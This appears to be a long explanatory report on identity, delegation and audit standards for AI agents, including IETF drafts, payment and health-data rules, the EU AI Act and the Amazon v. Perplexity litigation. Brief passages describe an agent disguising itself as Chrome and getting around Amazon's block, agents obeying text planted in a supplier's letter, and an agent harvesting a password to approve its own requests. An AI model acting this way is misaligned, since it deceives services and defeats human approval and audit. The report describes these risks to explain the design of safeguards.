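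Schwenkschuster and colleagues also advise the second company's server against issuing refresh tokens, because the matching agent could use one to keep obtaining access after Alice had logged out or her employer had cancelled her rights. Without a refresh token, the agent has to go back to the first company for a new grant. The IETF's leadership had approved the draft by August 2026, and in October it was waiting in the publication queue, which makes it the most advanced of the new proposals.

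A transaction token needs similar treatment at the boundary, because it may contain details of the company's internal systems. *Transaction Token Authorization Grant Profile for OAuth Identity and Authorization Chaining*, an individual draft by Fletcher, Kasselman and O'Dell (2026), links the two formats. Under this draft, the company's server reads the transaction token, removes what the partner shouldn't see, and issues a grant with the rest, so the token itself never leaves the company.

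The Identity Assertion JWT Authorization Grant, an adopted draft, applies the same pattern to workplace software. (A JWT, or JSON Web Token, is a common format for signed tokens.) Alice signs in once with her company's login provider. An application then exchanges proof of that login for a grant it can use at another service, such as a calendar, if the service trusts the same provider. This lets the company allow or forbid connections between applications in one place instead of managing each one separately.

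The draft's convenience makes attribution harder. Schwenkschuster and colleagues describe the same pattern in their examples, and note that the application obtains its access with no further action from the user. The grant names Alice, but her employer's policy allowed the access, and she may never have seen a screen asking whether this application could read her calendar. An investigator who finds "for Alice" in the calendar's log therefore shouldn't assume that she approved the access herself.

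### When the companies are strangers

Step 5 of identity chaining works only if the address firm already trusts a key from Alice's company. Suppose the matching agent instead finds a new address firm in an online directory, one that has never dealt with Alice's company. The new firm receives a token with a valid signature from "login.company.example", but a fraudster could register a similar web address and produce an equally valid signature.

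Reece divides the problem into two parts. *Acquisition* means obtaining the stranger's keys, and better infrastructure can solve it. *Binding* means establishing that those keys belong to the company they claim to represent, which at some point requires someone to connect a key to a real organisation. No protocol removes this step, but it takes less work with repetition. Once the address firm has checked the company, it can use the earlier keys to verify later ones. Reece also suggests matching the effort to the stakes. A firm might answer one address query on little evidence but demand much more before it releases a list of residents.

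In *Solving the Missing Trust Anchor in Dynamic Client Registration with CIMD*, Parecki (2026) objects that self-registration, OAuth's older method for applications a server doesn't already know, gives the server no basis for trusting them. *OAuth Client ID Metadata Document*, an adopted draft by Parecki and Smith (2026), makes the client_id a web address. The server retrieves a document from that address with the application's name and other details. Only someone who controls the address can change the document.

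This is a modest but useful advance, because a known web domain can usually be traced to a business. It mostly solves acquisition. The address may identify SalesHelper's maker, but it doesn't identify the deployer or Alice, and a fraudster can control a domain too. Parecki and Smith also acknowledge that the approach works less well for applications without a stable public address, such as one being developed on somebody's own machine.

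Another approach uses decentralised identifiers and verifiable credentials, and the World Wide Web Consortium (W3C) has published standards for both. A decentralised identifier (DID) is a name that its holder can create without a central registry and that others can use to find the holder's public keys. A verifiable credential is a set of signed statements about the person or thing that holds it. A chamber of commerce could sign a credential stating that a DID belongs to Alice's company, and the company could sign another stating that its agent may check addresses until Friday. The address firm would need to trust only the chamber.

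The DID alone wouldn't show who was behind it. The useful information comes from the credentials, which are only as reliable as their issuers, so this approach still needs an issuer that both companies accept. That issuer wouldn't have to be a login provider. The formats are general-purpose, so the companies would also have to agree on what "may check addresses" means.

Several formats also compete. *SPICE* (Flanagan, 2026) describes how different standards communities have produced overlapping models and terms. Flanagan co-chairs the IETF group of the same name, which works on making credentials interoperable. In July 2025, several participants in the OAuth group opposed adding DIDs to its credential format, according to meeting minutes (IETF, 2025). One said DIDs would make the format more complex and confusing, and another said conventional certificates were perfectly good.

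Cancelling permission is difficult even after the strangers have established trust. The address firm could check every request with Alice's company, but this would add delay, fail whenever the company's server was down, and let the company see every use of its agents' authority. The firm could instead keep a local list of cancelled credentials, but if it updated the list hourly, the agent of an employee dismissed at noon might keep working until nearly one. Reece doesn't claim to resolve this conflict, and asks only that the firm know how old its list is and refuse requests once the list is too old.

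No single party sees the whole chain. Alice's company has the instruction and the address firm has the request, so an investigator has to join their records afterwards. Reece sets out ten requirements for such chains but proposes no mechanism to meet them. Reece also found no mechanism in wide use that combines local checks with cancellation and a joined-up audit. In November, the IETF held a session on auditing agents, but it was exploratory and not a working group meeting.

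### Where the institutions stand

By December 2026, agent identity standards that work inside one company were much further along than those for strangers and consumers. In the table, "published" means that a standards body or open project has finished the document, though some products may not support it yet.

| Work | Body | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Token exchange, including nested "act" | IETF | Published standard, 2020 |
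| SPIFFE | Open-source project | Published specification |
| DIDs and verifiable credentials | W3C | Published standards |
| Identity chaining | IETF OAuth group | Adopted draft, approved for publication |
| Transaction tokens | IETF OAuth group | Adopted draft |
| Identity Assertion JWT Authorization Grant | IETF OAuth group | Adopted draft |
| Client ID Metadata Document | IETF OAuth group | Adopted draft |
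| Workload credentials and proofs | IETF WIMSE group | Adopted drafts |
| Agent instances, actor profiles, verifiable actor chains, approval challenges | Individual authors | Individual drafts |
| Transfer of transaction tokens, requirements for delegation between companies | Individual authors | Individual drafts |
| Agent identity demonstration | NIST | Proposal, with a project planned |
| AI Agent Standards Initiative | NIST | Programme of work, not a standard |
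| Authenticators for consumer agents | FIDO Alliance | Early work |
| Joint guidance | CISA and partner agencies | Published guidance, not a standard |

NIST is testing and combining existing standards more than writing new ones. In a February 2026 concept paper, Booth and colleagues proposed building example systems in a laboratory from commercial products and publishing a practice guide. Besides OAuth, SPIFFE and MCP, they listed SCIM, a published standard for creating and removing accounts across many systems. SCIM receives less attention than token formats, but it addresses the ordinary problem of agent accounts that outlast the job they were set up for.

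Comments closed on 2 April. After more than 600 responses, Galluzzo gave a talk on 10 November with "next steps" in its title, and the talk's description still listed the demonstration as "planned". A successful demonstration could give companies a tested pattern for their own staff assistants, security agents and coding agents, but not for their customers' agents.

The AI Agent Standards Initiative is a separate effort by NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation. The center also issued the request for information on agent security that the OpenID Foundation answered in March. Booth and colleagues say their questions complement that request but are distinct from it.

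The OpenID Foundation's white paper and its reply to NIST are recommendations, but the foundation also publishes specifications that agents can use. One is the Continuous Access Evaluation Profile, which lets services alert each other to events such as a cancelled session or a changed credential. This could shorten the hour in which a dismissed employee's agent keeps working, if the two companies have already set up the exchange. According to DeCock, members were due to vote by 10 October on a narrower version that would make different products work together more reliably. The foundation has also started a group with the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) to make competing credential formats easier to use together.

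Companies can use the 2026 joint guidance from the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and its partners to decide how to run their agents, but it doesn't give them a shared way to read each other's tokens.

Standards for consumers' agents are the least developed. The FIDO Alliance, an industry body best known for passkeys, is looking at ways to give an agent its own authenticator and bind it to the user's identity. A bank could then recognise both the customer and the agent without the customer handing over a password. NIST said in August that this work was "still in early phases".

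## Audit: proving who authorised an action

An audit can begin even when nothing has gone wrong. Suppose Alice's agent merged 3,000 pairs of customer records between July and September, and every merge was correct. In October, an auditor picks 25 of the merges and asks the company to show who authorised each one and that they were entitled to do so. The database log has "user=alice" beside all 25.

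After a failure, an investigator can spend days matching transcripts with logs to work out what most likely happened. Nobody will do that for 25 harmless merges, so the auditor depends on records the company made at the time. If those records don't show that someone with the right authority approved a merge, the auditor reports a weakness, even if the merge itself was good.

The company can easily show that Alice was allowed to merge records, because it has a list of who may do so. It is harder to show that she decided to make the 25 merges. If her manager signed a note in June that let the agent merge exact duplicates, the auditor can compare the merges with the note. But the auditor can't tell from the log whether the agent made them, and merges that Alice made by hand might need a different approval.

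When Alice and her agent share a login, she can credibly blame the agent for a merge, which weakens non-repudiation. If approval prompts come so often that people stop reading them, she can also credibly deny that she decided to merge.

### What the rules require of a name

The security rule under HIPAA, the main US law on health information, covers hospitals, insurers and the firms that handle data for them. As of July 2026, *Technical safeguards*, in the US government's online edition of federal regulations (eCFR), requires these organisations to "assign a unique name and/or number for identifying and tracking user identity". They must limit access to the people "or software programs" to which they have granted rights, verify that a person or entity seeking access is who or what it claims to be, and record and examine activity in their systems.

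A doctor's agent might log in to a telemedicine portal with the doctor's password. If the organisation running the portal never granted the agent access rights, this appears to break the rule, which treats software as needing rights of its own. A lawyer could argue that the doctor is the one seeking access, with the agent as a tool, and the rule's wording doesn't settle the point. If the organisation did approve the agent, that problem is resolved, but the portal still identifies the user as the doctor. These safeguards also don't list what a log entry must contain, so an organisation could comply with them and still have no record of who authorised a particular act.

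Businesses that handle payment cards follow the PCI Security Standards Council's *Payment Card Industry Data Security Standard* (2024), or PCI DSS, which the card industry enforces mostly through contracts. Under requirement 8.2.1, every user needs a unique ID before getting access. The objective is that "all actions by all users are attributable to an individual", according to the copy of the requirement in WithPCI's *All users are assigned a unique ID*. Assessors check this by examining the audit logs.

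An assessor who reads only the log will always find an individual, Alice. The next requirement, on shared credentials, is the problem. According to WithPCI's *Group, shared, or generic IDs, or other shared authentication credentials*, a business may use them only in exceptional circumstances, for no longer than necessary, with a documented reason and explicit management approval. It must also confirm the user's identity before granting access. The council's FAQ *Does PCI DSS Requirement 8.2.2 allow users to share authentication credentials?* adds that this applies to everyone's credentials, not only administrators'. An agent's daily use of Alice's login would be hard to justify as an exceptional circumstance.

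The requirement applies only if the agent counts as a second user. The PCI Security Standards Council's *PCI DSS Glossary of Terms, Abbreviations, and Acronyms* (2022) describes an account as identifying "an individual or process", so a program can have its own account, but this doesn't establish whether a program using a person's account is a separate user. Letting an agent use a person's account defeats the purpose of the requirement, but a company could still argue that the wording doesn't cover it.

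If five people in the finance department sent requests to one agent running as Alice, many entries in the audit log would name her for actions she neither performed nor requested. Those entries couldn't be used to show that she authorised the actions.

The PCI Security Standards Council took a clearer position in September 2025. Its *AI Principles* advises businesses to give AI systems their own credentials that are easy to track and revoke. It also recommends logs that trace each action to the system that performed it, with the prompts and reasoning where possible, and one responsible person even where a large team runs the system. The guidance adds no new requirements, but it states that AI systems must comply with existing ones.

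The reverse confusion can arise when a person logs in by hand to an account meant for a program. WithPCI's *Audit logs capture all actions taken by any individual with administrative access* reproduces a PCI DSS requirement that covers "any interactive use of application or system accounts". The logs must therefore also record the commands an administrator types as "records-agent-7".

NIST's *Security and Privacy Controls for Information Systems and Organizations* (2020), usually called SP 800-53, is a catalogue of safeguards that US federal agencies must draw on and many companies adopt. Control AU-3 requires audit records to include the type of event, when and where it happened, its source, its outcome, and the identity of any individuals, subjects or objects associated with it. A running program counts as a subject under SP 800-53, so a record that omits the agent is incomplete.

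The catalogue's control on non-repudiation, AU-10, calls for irrefutable evidence that an individual, "or process acting on behalf of an individual", performed an action. This wording helps Alice's company because the evidence doesn't have to distinguish Alice from her agent. Provided nobody stole the credential, "user=alice" is decent evidence that either Alice or something she set running made the merge, though it can't show which. The evidence is weaker still if a stranger's planted text redirected the agent, because the agent then used Alice's authority without acting on her behalf in any useful sense. AU-10 also covers only the actions that an organisation selects, and NIST includes it only in the baseline for high-impact systems.

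### Article 12 of the EU AI Act

The text of Article 12 of the European Union's AI Act is much narrower than a general duty to record who did what with an AI system, though people often cite it as one.

The article applies to high-risk systems, which include software for screening job applicants but not, ordinarily, an agent that merges customer records. These systems must be able to log events automatically throughout their lifetime. The logs must help people spot risks and substantial modifications, monitor the system after its sale, and supervise it in use. None of these requirements mentions naming the user or anyone who gave permission.

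Only the third paragraph requires logs to identify people, and it covers remote biometric identification, such as a camera system that compares faces in a station with a database of wanted people. The logs for these systems must include the period of each use, the database searched, the input that produced a match, and the identity of the people who verified the result under Article 14(5). That article requires at least two competent people to confirm a match separately before anyone acts on it, with an exception for some policing and border work.

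Even here, the law requires the names of those who checked the output, but not of the person who started or authorised the search. If a recruiter ran a high-risk screening agent under a colleague's login, that alone would not breach Article 12, though it might well break other rules.

Under the Act as adopted in 2024, these duties were to begin for systems of this kind on 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them to 2 December 2027 at the latest. Older compliance guides may still give the August date, so it is worth checking against the amended text.

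### One person in two roles

Separation of duties is a rule that no one may complete a sensitive task alone. A company might require one employee to propose a change to a supplier's bank details and another to approve it. An employee who wanted to steal would then need an accomplice, and a typing error would go through only if both people missed it.

Suppose an agent using Alice's credentials proposes the change, and Alice reads and approves it. The log shows her name for both the proposal and the approval. The table compares this with two other arrangements.

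| What happened | Proposed by | Approved by | What an auditor might wrongly conclude |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alice's agent proposed the change under her login, and she approved it | alice | alice | Nobody checked the proposal |
| Alice's agent proposed it through a shared finance account, and she approved it | finance-shared | alice | Two people took part |
| Alice proposed it, and Bob's agent approved it under his login | alice | bob | Bob looked at it |

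In the first case, the log makes the company's controls look a little weaker than they were, because Alice did check the agent's work and might have caught a wrong digit. But her approval was no protection against fraud of her own, since she could have told the agent to propose sending the supplier's money to her cousin and then approved the change herself. A system is therefore right to refuse a change that lists the same person as proposer and approver.

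When someone has an agent make a change through a shared account and then approves it under their own name, the change passes any software check that only compares names, even though no second person reviewed it. Giving the agent its own identity doesn't fix this, because "records-agent-7" and "alice" are also different names. Software teams have this problem when coding agents get their own accounts. To compare people instead of names, the company has to record who gave the agent its task and bar that person from approving the change.

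Bob's case is the most troubling because the log looks perfect, with two employees' names in the right order, even though Bob never saw the request. His agent may have approved it because the supplier's letter contained a sentence instructing it to. The PCI Security Standards Council's guidance advises against letting AI systems give management-level approvals, because they can't accept responsibility, but allows them to supply information to whoever decides.

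The same difficulty arises over who reads the logs, because an agent that summarises a log of its own actions is reviewing its own work. The council accepts that AI can summarise logs, but the worst case it describes is a system that keeps reporting that all is well when it isn't.

### The AUDIT proposal

The existing rules were written for a log that belongs to one organisation. When work passes between several companies' agents, each company holds only part of the evidence. *An Architecture for Auditing Agent Delegation and Interactions* (Kühlewind and Birkholz, 2026), an IETF draft, proposes a way to connect the parts. Kühlewind (Ericsson) and Birkholz (Fraunhofer SIT) published the current version on 7 September.

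The user's software records the prompts and approvals. The agent records its actions and what authority it passed on. The outside service records the request as it arrived, which may not match the agent's description of it. A fourth type of record tracks changes in permission, such as a new approval or an expiry, so an auditor can work out what the agent was authorised to do at any given moment.

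Each request carries a shared context that links the records. It includes an identifier for the whole job, a reference to the preceding event, the name of whoever is acting and, where relevant, the name of the party they act for. The context could go in the access token or in the headers of a web request. The draft is still rough on details. Its text puts the user in a token's "sub" field, but its sample token has the agent there. Kühlewind and Birkholz warn that the examples are placeholders.

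The records go to a store outside the agent's control. According to the paper, an agent that keeps its own records can produce useful diagnostic data but can't by itself provide non-repudiation to a third party. The paper also allows a less demanding alternative, in which each agent keeps its own records and sends copies to the store of the agent it is dealing with. This requires more trust in the companies that operate the agents.

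Two optional additions strengthen the evidence. Attestation ties a record to proof of what software was running, and in what configuration, when the event occurred. It can be as weak as the agent's own signature or as strong as a check by an independent verifier. A transparency log is an append-only list, which may be public, that issues a receipt for each record. Once a company has the receipt, nobody can deny that the record existed or swap it for another. To keep the contents private, the log can hold only a hash, which is a short fingerprint of the record. Neither addition makes a false record true, so if an airline registers a false entry, the log will preserve it.

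Kühlewind and Birkholz illustrate all this with a traveller who asks an agent for a cheap flight. The agent contacts a booking agency's agent, which contacts an airline's agent, and the traveller ends up with a business-class ticket that can't be cancelled. Without linked records, the traveller can't tell which of the three agents was at fault, and so has little to support a request for a refund. The records might look like this, with invented wording and prices:

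| Who made the record | Type | Content |
|---|---|---|
| Traveller's app | Interaction | "Book me a cheap flight to Lisbon on Friday" |
| Traveller's agent | Delegation | Agency's agent may book one economy seat for up to €250 |
| Agency's agent | Delegation | Airline's agent may book one seat in any class for up to €1,200 |
| Airline's booking system | Service | One business-class seat, €1,140, no cancellation |

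The auditor reads down the chain to find where the limit changed. Here the agency's agent raised it from €250 in economy class to €1,200 in any class, so the traveller should complain to the agency. If the traveller's own agent had passed on the €1,200 limit, the fault would lie with that agent. If both delegation records had shown the €250 limit, the auditor would suspect the airline.

The separate records help most when two parties disagree. Suppose the agency recorded a request for economy class, but the airline recorded the same request as "any class". One of the records is wrong, and an auditor with only one company's log would not see the conflict.

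The traveller wrote "cheap" and left the agent to choose a price limit. If the agent had chosen €400 on a day when seats cost €90, the records would show exactly what it did, but not whether the traveller wanted that. The traveller also never mentioned cancellation, so no agent broke a recorded limit on that point. Kühlewind and Birkholz want users to state their intent in a verifiable form. A signed prompt would prove that the traveller wrote "cheap", but people could still dispute what the word meant.

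### Gaps in the proposal, and its status

The draft acknowledges that its design can't solve the problem if a service refuses to record what happened or if the operators of all the parts collude. In the flight example, the airline has an obvious reason not to cooperate if its own agent made the mistake. The design is also meant for checking transactions afterwards, and blocking bad ones is out of scope.

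Sweeney, an engineer at Cred, which sells credential delegation, raised a more basic objection to the proposed charter on an IETF mailing list. Consumers let agents log in as them to shop on sites such as eBay, and a site of this kind may have no authorisation server and identify visitors only by a session cookie. Sweeney asked for a form of receipt that works there too, and for guidance on chains in which some steps use cookies or API keys. Cred would benefit from such a standard, but the objection is sound. The lack of evidence is worst where agents use human credentials, and a shop that receives only Alice's cookie has no reason to record her agent's involvement. Her agent's own records would still exist, but nothing on the shop's side would confirm them.

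Linked records add to the privacy problem of shared identifiers because, as Flanagan points out, they may also reveal what a person was trying to do and which decisions they were willing to delegate. Kühlewind and Birkholz suggest using different identifiers for different services, or encrypting the identifier so that only the auditor can read it. Even a hash in a transparency log shows that something happened at a certain time.

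The proposal is a long way from being a standard. It is an individual draft that expires in March 2027 unless its authors renew it. In *Agent Use of Delegation and Interaction Traceability (AUDIT)*, Kühlewind (2026) asked the IETF in May for a "birds of a feather" session, an initial discussion of a topic (IETF, *Birds of a Feather (BOF)*), with the aim of forming a working group. The draft's two authors and a Microsoft engineer backed the request. The IETF declined it on 6 July, according to the request's history.

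A session took place at the November IETF meeting in San Francisco. The agenda barred presentations of draft solutions. It scheduled talks on the difference between logging and auditing and on uses by consumers and companies, followed by half an hour of open debate on the scope and charter. Under the charter that Kühlewind and Birkholz circulated in May, the group would supply technical building blocks and leave auditing policies and compliance frameworks to others. Even a finished standard would therefore not specify how much evidence Alice's auditor needs.

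### Whether an approval proves a decision

Many companies would answer the auditor by making the agent ask Alice before each merge. Under the AUDIT draft, her approval would produce a record of a change in permission. Here is a shortened version, adapted to the customer database:

```
{
  "type": "authorization_transition",
  "timestamp": "2026-09-15T14:02:00Z",
  "previous_state": { "scope": ["records.read"] },
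  "new_state": { "scope": ["records.read", "records.merge"] },
  "trigger": { "type": "user_approval" },
  "actor": { "type": "user", "id": "alice" }
}
```

This is better than "user=alice" beside a merge, because it separates the approval from the act and shows what changed, but it doesn't show that Alice read the request. NIST compares the problem to a known attack on login systems, in which a thief who already has someone's password sends repeated login prompts to the owner's phone until the owner presses "approve" to make them stop. An agent that asks too often also trains people to approve requests just to make them stop. NIST concludes that habitual clicking undermines the non-repudiation and accountability that the approvals were meant to provide.

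Suppose the log records Alice approving 180 merges of customer records in six minutes, or one every two seconds. Nobody can compare two customers' names, addresses and order histories in that time. Alice can credibly say she never decided that those merges were correct, but she can't deny pressing the button. Her manager may fairly ask why she kept pressing it, and she may fairly reply that the company built a process nobody could follow with care.

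An auditor can treat some approvals as stronger evidence than others, based on how long Alice took to click after the prompt appeared and whether she has ever refused a request. A high acceptance rate by itself proves little, since most of the requests may deserve approval. A company could learn more by slipping in a few plainly wrong merges and counting how many Alice stops.

It could also ask her less often. NIST mentions "flight plans", which a person approves before the agent starts work. For tasks such as installing software updates, the PCI Security Standards Council accepts anything from one blanket approval to a separate approval for each machine, depending on the risk. Alice might approve one written plan that lets the agent merge up to 500 records until Friday, provided the name, address and tax number all match. The auditor can then check each of the 25 sampled merges against those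 conditions.

I expect one plan that Alice read to be better evidence than 500 clicks she didn't think about. But by approving the plan, she authorises merges she will never see, and the plan won't cover every unusual case. Changes to a supplier's bank details should still go to another person one at a time.

Even a well-designed prompt fails if the agent can answer it. The MCP standard has a feature called elicitation, which lets an agent ask its user for more information during a task. The standard warns against using it for sensitive information, but NIST notes that an agent could use it to request a password. If Alice answers every prompt by habit, she may well type hers in. The agent could then log in as her and approve its own next request, and the record would show that she approved it.

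## When the law treats the agent's act as the user's own

An auditor may accept that Alice never looked at what her agent did, but a retailer, a bank or a judge may still treat the act as hers. American law has separate tests for who entered a computer system, who made a contract and who authorised a payment, and the answers can differ even when one agent did all three in a single session.

### Amazon v. Perplexity

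The leading case on access concerns Comet, a web browser from the AI company Perplexity. Comet's agent, called the Assistant, can shop on Amazon through the user's logged-in account.

*Demand to Cease and Desist* (Kaba, 2025), a letter of 31 October from Amazon's lawyer, dates the dispute to November 2024, when Perplexity was placing customers' orders through a few Amazon accounts that it managed itself. Perplexity agreed to stop. In August 2025 Amazon noticed Comet's agent working inside customers' own accounts while identifying itself as Google Chrome. Amazon asked Perplexity to label the agent, Perplexity refused, and Amazon blocked it. Within 24 hours, Perplexity released a version that got around the block. This is Amazon's account, and Perplexity disputes that it knowingly changed how the agent identified itself.

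Amazon sued Perplexity on 4 November 2025. PPC Land's *Amazon sues Perplexity over covert AI agent access to marketplace* describes the suit as Amazon's first legal action against an AI company over shopping agents. Amazon relied on the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), the main federal law against hacking, and on a similar California statute. The CFAA makes it a crime to intentionally access a computer without authorisation and obtain information from it. A victim who loses at least $5,000 in a year can also sue. Amazon's terms required agents to identify themselves and restricted them to the public parts of the site, according to Cooley's *Court Finds AI Agent May Violate State Federal Law* (2026). Jones Day's *Authorized by the User, Blocked by the Platform* (2026) reports Perplexity's reply that Amazon wanted to suppress a rival product that undermined Amazon's advertising and upselling.

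On 9 March 2026, Judge Maxine Chesney granted Amazon a preliminary injunction, an order meant to last until the case is decided. She found strong evidence that Comet entered password-protected accounts with the user's permission but without Amazon's. The order never took effect because the appeals court suspended it while hearing the appeal.

Chesney relied on *Facebook v. Power Ventures*, a 2016 decision by the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states. Power ran a website that gathered a person's contacts from several social networks. As part of a promotion, and with its users' consent, it had messages sent to their friends within Facebook. Facebook sent a cease-and-desist letter, but Power continued. The court held that Power had violated the CFAA because it needed Facebook's permission as well as its users'. If the same rule applies to agents, a customer's consent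 is not enough once Amazon has told the agent's developer to keep out.

### Why the court said the user had entered

The Ninth Circuit threw out the injunction on 4 August 2026. Judge Milan Smith's opinion in *Amazon.com Services, LLC v. Perplexity AI, Inc* (2026) never reached the question of authorisation, because the court decided that Perplexity probably hadn't accessed Amazon's computers at all. That conclusion depends on how Comet works:

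1. The user asks the Assistant to find something on Amazon.
2. The Assistant takes a screenshot of the page that the browser is displaying on the user's computer.
3. It sends the screenshot to Perplexity's servers.
4. The servers send back instructions on how to navigate the site.
5. The browser, still on the user's computer, carries them out and contacts Amazon.

On the evidence before the court, Perplexity's servers never communicated directly with Amazon's. The CFAA applies to "whoever" accesses a computer. The court took "whoever" to mean a person and called the Assistant "a tool, not a person for statutory purposes", so either the user or Perplexity had to be the one who entered Amazon's computers. The court chose the user, because Perplexity did not enter Amazon's servers merely by receiving screenshots and returning instructions.

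Smith also invoked the rule of lenity, under which courts read an ambiguous criminal statute in the defendant's favour. If Perplexity's access was a crime, its customers might be guilty of aiding it, and Smith doubted that Congress had meant to expose people to prosecution for shopping with an AI browser.

The court did little to distinguish *Power Ventures*. Smith wrote that the new case differed from it "in several respects" but clearly explained only one, that the earlier court had assumed Power accessed Facebook without discussing the point. Cooley's later summary, *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA*, offers a better distinction. According to Cooley, Power's own systems caused messages to go out on Facebook without first passing through a user's machine. That would explain the different results, although the court didn't state it explicitly.

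Smith limited the ruling to the meaning of "access" in two statutes, on the facts presented so far. The court did not decide whether Perplexity might be liable in tort (the law of civil wrongs) for what the Assistant does, or whether a developer with more control over its agent could be the one gaining access. The court also assessed only who is likely to win and did not issue a final judgment.

Amazon asked the full Ninth Circuit to reconsider, calling the Assistant "uniquely reckless", as Law360's *Amazon Wants Full 9th Circ. To Rethink Block On Perplexity AI* reported. The court refused on 10 September, according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026).

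Amazon then filed an amended complaint. Constantin (2026), in *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court*, reports that Amazon accuses Perplexity of making a statement to the Ninth Circuit that was inconsistent with the activity of Perplexity's own servers, and that Amazon now relies on contract law rather than hacking law. The August ruling depends heavily on which machines contacted Amazon, so if Amazon proves that Perplexity's servers did so directly, a court could rule differently on access.

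### Where the agent runs and whose errand it is on

A test based on whose computer sends the request will give odd results. Suppose Alice and Bob each ask an agent to reorder the same detergent. Alice's agent runs in a browser on her laptop, while Bob's uses his login in a browser on the developer's servers. Under the August ruling, Alice entered Amazon's computers. In Bob's case, the developer might be the one who entered them, even though Bob gave the same instruction and Amazon received much the same clicks.

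Many agents already work as Bob's does. Wu (2026), in *Agentic AI Deserves a Presumption of Authorization*, a commentary for a Harvard law journal, cites ChatGPT's agent, which uses its own virtual computer. Wu considers architecture too fragile a basis for deciding who accessed a system. Developers can also change an agent's architecture. A company worried about the CFAA could route its agent's traffic through customers' laptops without making the agent any safer or more obedient.

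In *AI Agents and the CFAA*, a post for the Volokh Conspiracy blog at Reason, the law professor Orin Kerr (2026) applies a test he first proposed in 2016 for shared passwords. A person who gets a password from the account holder is authorised if and only if they are acting as the account holder's agent. Kerr once gave an assistant the password to a Gmail account and asked her to collect his students' assignments from it. Legally, he writes, "she was me" for that job. By contrast, a man named Rich paid an employee of one of LendingTree's customers for a password, then used it to enrich himself. He was in the same position as a thief, even though the employee gave him the password willingly.

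For AI agents, the test is what the user asked for, regardless of where the software runs. Bob's permission would cover the detergent order. It would not cover the developer also using his session to collect Amazon's prices for its own product.

Wu proposes a similar rule, under which a court would presume that an agent carrying out a user's task has the user's right of access, unless the website shows that a particular visit served the developer's own ends. Wu draws on a 2018 case in which Oracle's licensees had hired Rimini Street to download support material for them. Rimini used automated tools that Oracle's terms prohibited. The Ninth Circuit held that this did not violate California's computer crime statute, because the licensees were entitled to the material and only the method broke Oracle's terms.

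This approach is fairer to users than one based on the location of a server, but it is harder to apply. Amazon can see the agent's requests but not the instruction behind them. Wu acknowledges this but replies that websites can examine the requests they receive and obtain the rest through discovery, the stage of a lawsuit in which each side must hand over relevant evidence. Discovery is an expensive way to establish the reason for a small purchase. A single visit can also serve both the user and the developer, as when the agent completes Bob's order and the developer keeps the screenshots to improve its product. And an agent that obeys text planted by a stranger is no longer doing what the user asked, even though nobody at the developer chose that.

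Kerr also points out that the login in *Power Ventures* protected private messages, whereas many shops use accounts mainly to keep track of customers and send them offers. It is unclear whether hacking law treats the area behind such a login as private. An Amazon account serves both purposes, since it holds addresses, payment details and past orders as well as recommendations.

### What the ruling leaves users exposed to

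The ruling helped Perplexity by treating its customer as the person who accessed Amazon's site. In a comment on McCarthy's *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon* (2026), which he published on his blog, law professor Eric Goldman asks whether Amazon could bring hacking claims against the users instead.

Such a claim would be hard to win against an ordinary customer. The customer has a valid account, and in *Van Buren v. United States* (2021) the Supreme Court held that someone entitled to information in a database doesn't break the CFAA by looking it up for a forbidden purpose. Using a browser that Amazon forbids looks like a similar breach of the rules. The Ninth Circuit was also clearly reluctant to treat Comet's users as criminals. The risk would be greater if Amazon closed a customer's account and told the customer to stay away, and the customer then sent an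 agent back in through someone else's login.

Contract claims are more realistic. In a footnote, Smith wrote that Amazon can still regulate access through its terms of service for users. IAPP's *Amazon Perplexity dispute raises questions over AI agent liability* points out that those terms apply to customers who "use, allow, enable, or cause the deployment of an Agent", not to companies like Perplexity. On that reading, the customer breaks the agreement by switching the agent on.

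Amazon could sue a customer for breach, but it would struggle to show that one purchase by an agent had cost it much. Closing the account would be cheaper and would hurt the customer more, since they could lose access to stored purchases and subscriptions. Accounts differ on whether Amazon has done this. The IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, reports that Amazon suspended some customers' accounts and then reversed course, while Wu finds nothing in the court record suggesting that Amazon terminated any user's account for directing the Assistant. Both may be right, because a brief suspension need not appear in the court record.

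In September Amazon took a milder step against Muse, an assistant from Meta. It told customers who sent Muse to shop there that an unauthorised agent's access broke the conditions "to which our customers have agreed", according to Constantin. Amazon complained that Muse did not identify itself and seemed to store customers' credentials. Meta had said at Muse's launch that the agent could use what people shared without seeing their passwords. Neither company's position would help a customer who had agreed to Amazon's terms and then broken them.

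In Goldman's view, websites need some legal power to keep out unwanted visitors but tend to claim too much of it, and few people check the terms of every site they use. An agent makes the problem worse because it may visit dozens of sites in an afternoon, each with terms its user has never opened.

### A contract nobody read

Suppose Alice tells her agent to buy an office chair for no more than $200. The agent goes through a retailer's checkout in her browser session and orders one for $900.

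She can't escape the contract just by showing that she never saw the checkout page. The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act (UETA) is a 1999 model law that every American state has adopted except New York, which has its own statute. UETA covers "electronic agents", programs used to initiate an action or respond to electronic messages without a person reviewing each step. Under section 14, two parties' electronic agents can form a contract even if no individual knew what the agents were doing. A program can also form a contract with an individual, as when someone buys from an online shop.

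Under a similar rule in the federal E-SIGN Act of 2000, a court may not refuse to enforce a contract solely because an electronic agent was involved, so long as the agent's action is "legally attributable to the person to be bound". Other law determines when an action is attributable to that person.

Under Section 9 of UETA, an electronic record or signature is attributable to a person if it was that person's act. A party may prove this "in any manner", including by showing how well a security procedure works. To show that the chair order was Alice's act, the retailer could point to her login, her saved address and her usual device. She could answer that a thief had used her password, and if she proved it, the order would not be her act. Answering that her own agent placed the order would help her much less, because UETA's official comments treat an electronic agent as a tool of the person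 who uses it, so its actions count as that person's own.

According to the comments, a tool has no will of its own, and whoever employs one is generally responsible for the results. The drafters foresaw that artificial intelligence might produce programs that learn from experience and write new instructions for themselves, and they expected courts to adapt the definition if that happened. A judge could therefore decide that an agent that ignores a clear $200 limit is no longer acting as Alice's tool. But the retailer has done nothing wrong and has no way to know about the limit, so there is little reason to make it bear the consequences of the mistake.

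Even when the order is attributed to Alice, its effect under section 9 depends on the context, any agreement between the parties, and other law. She could still argue that the terms were unlawful or that she had made a legally relevant mistake.

### Authority without a human agent

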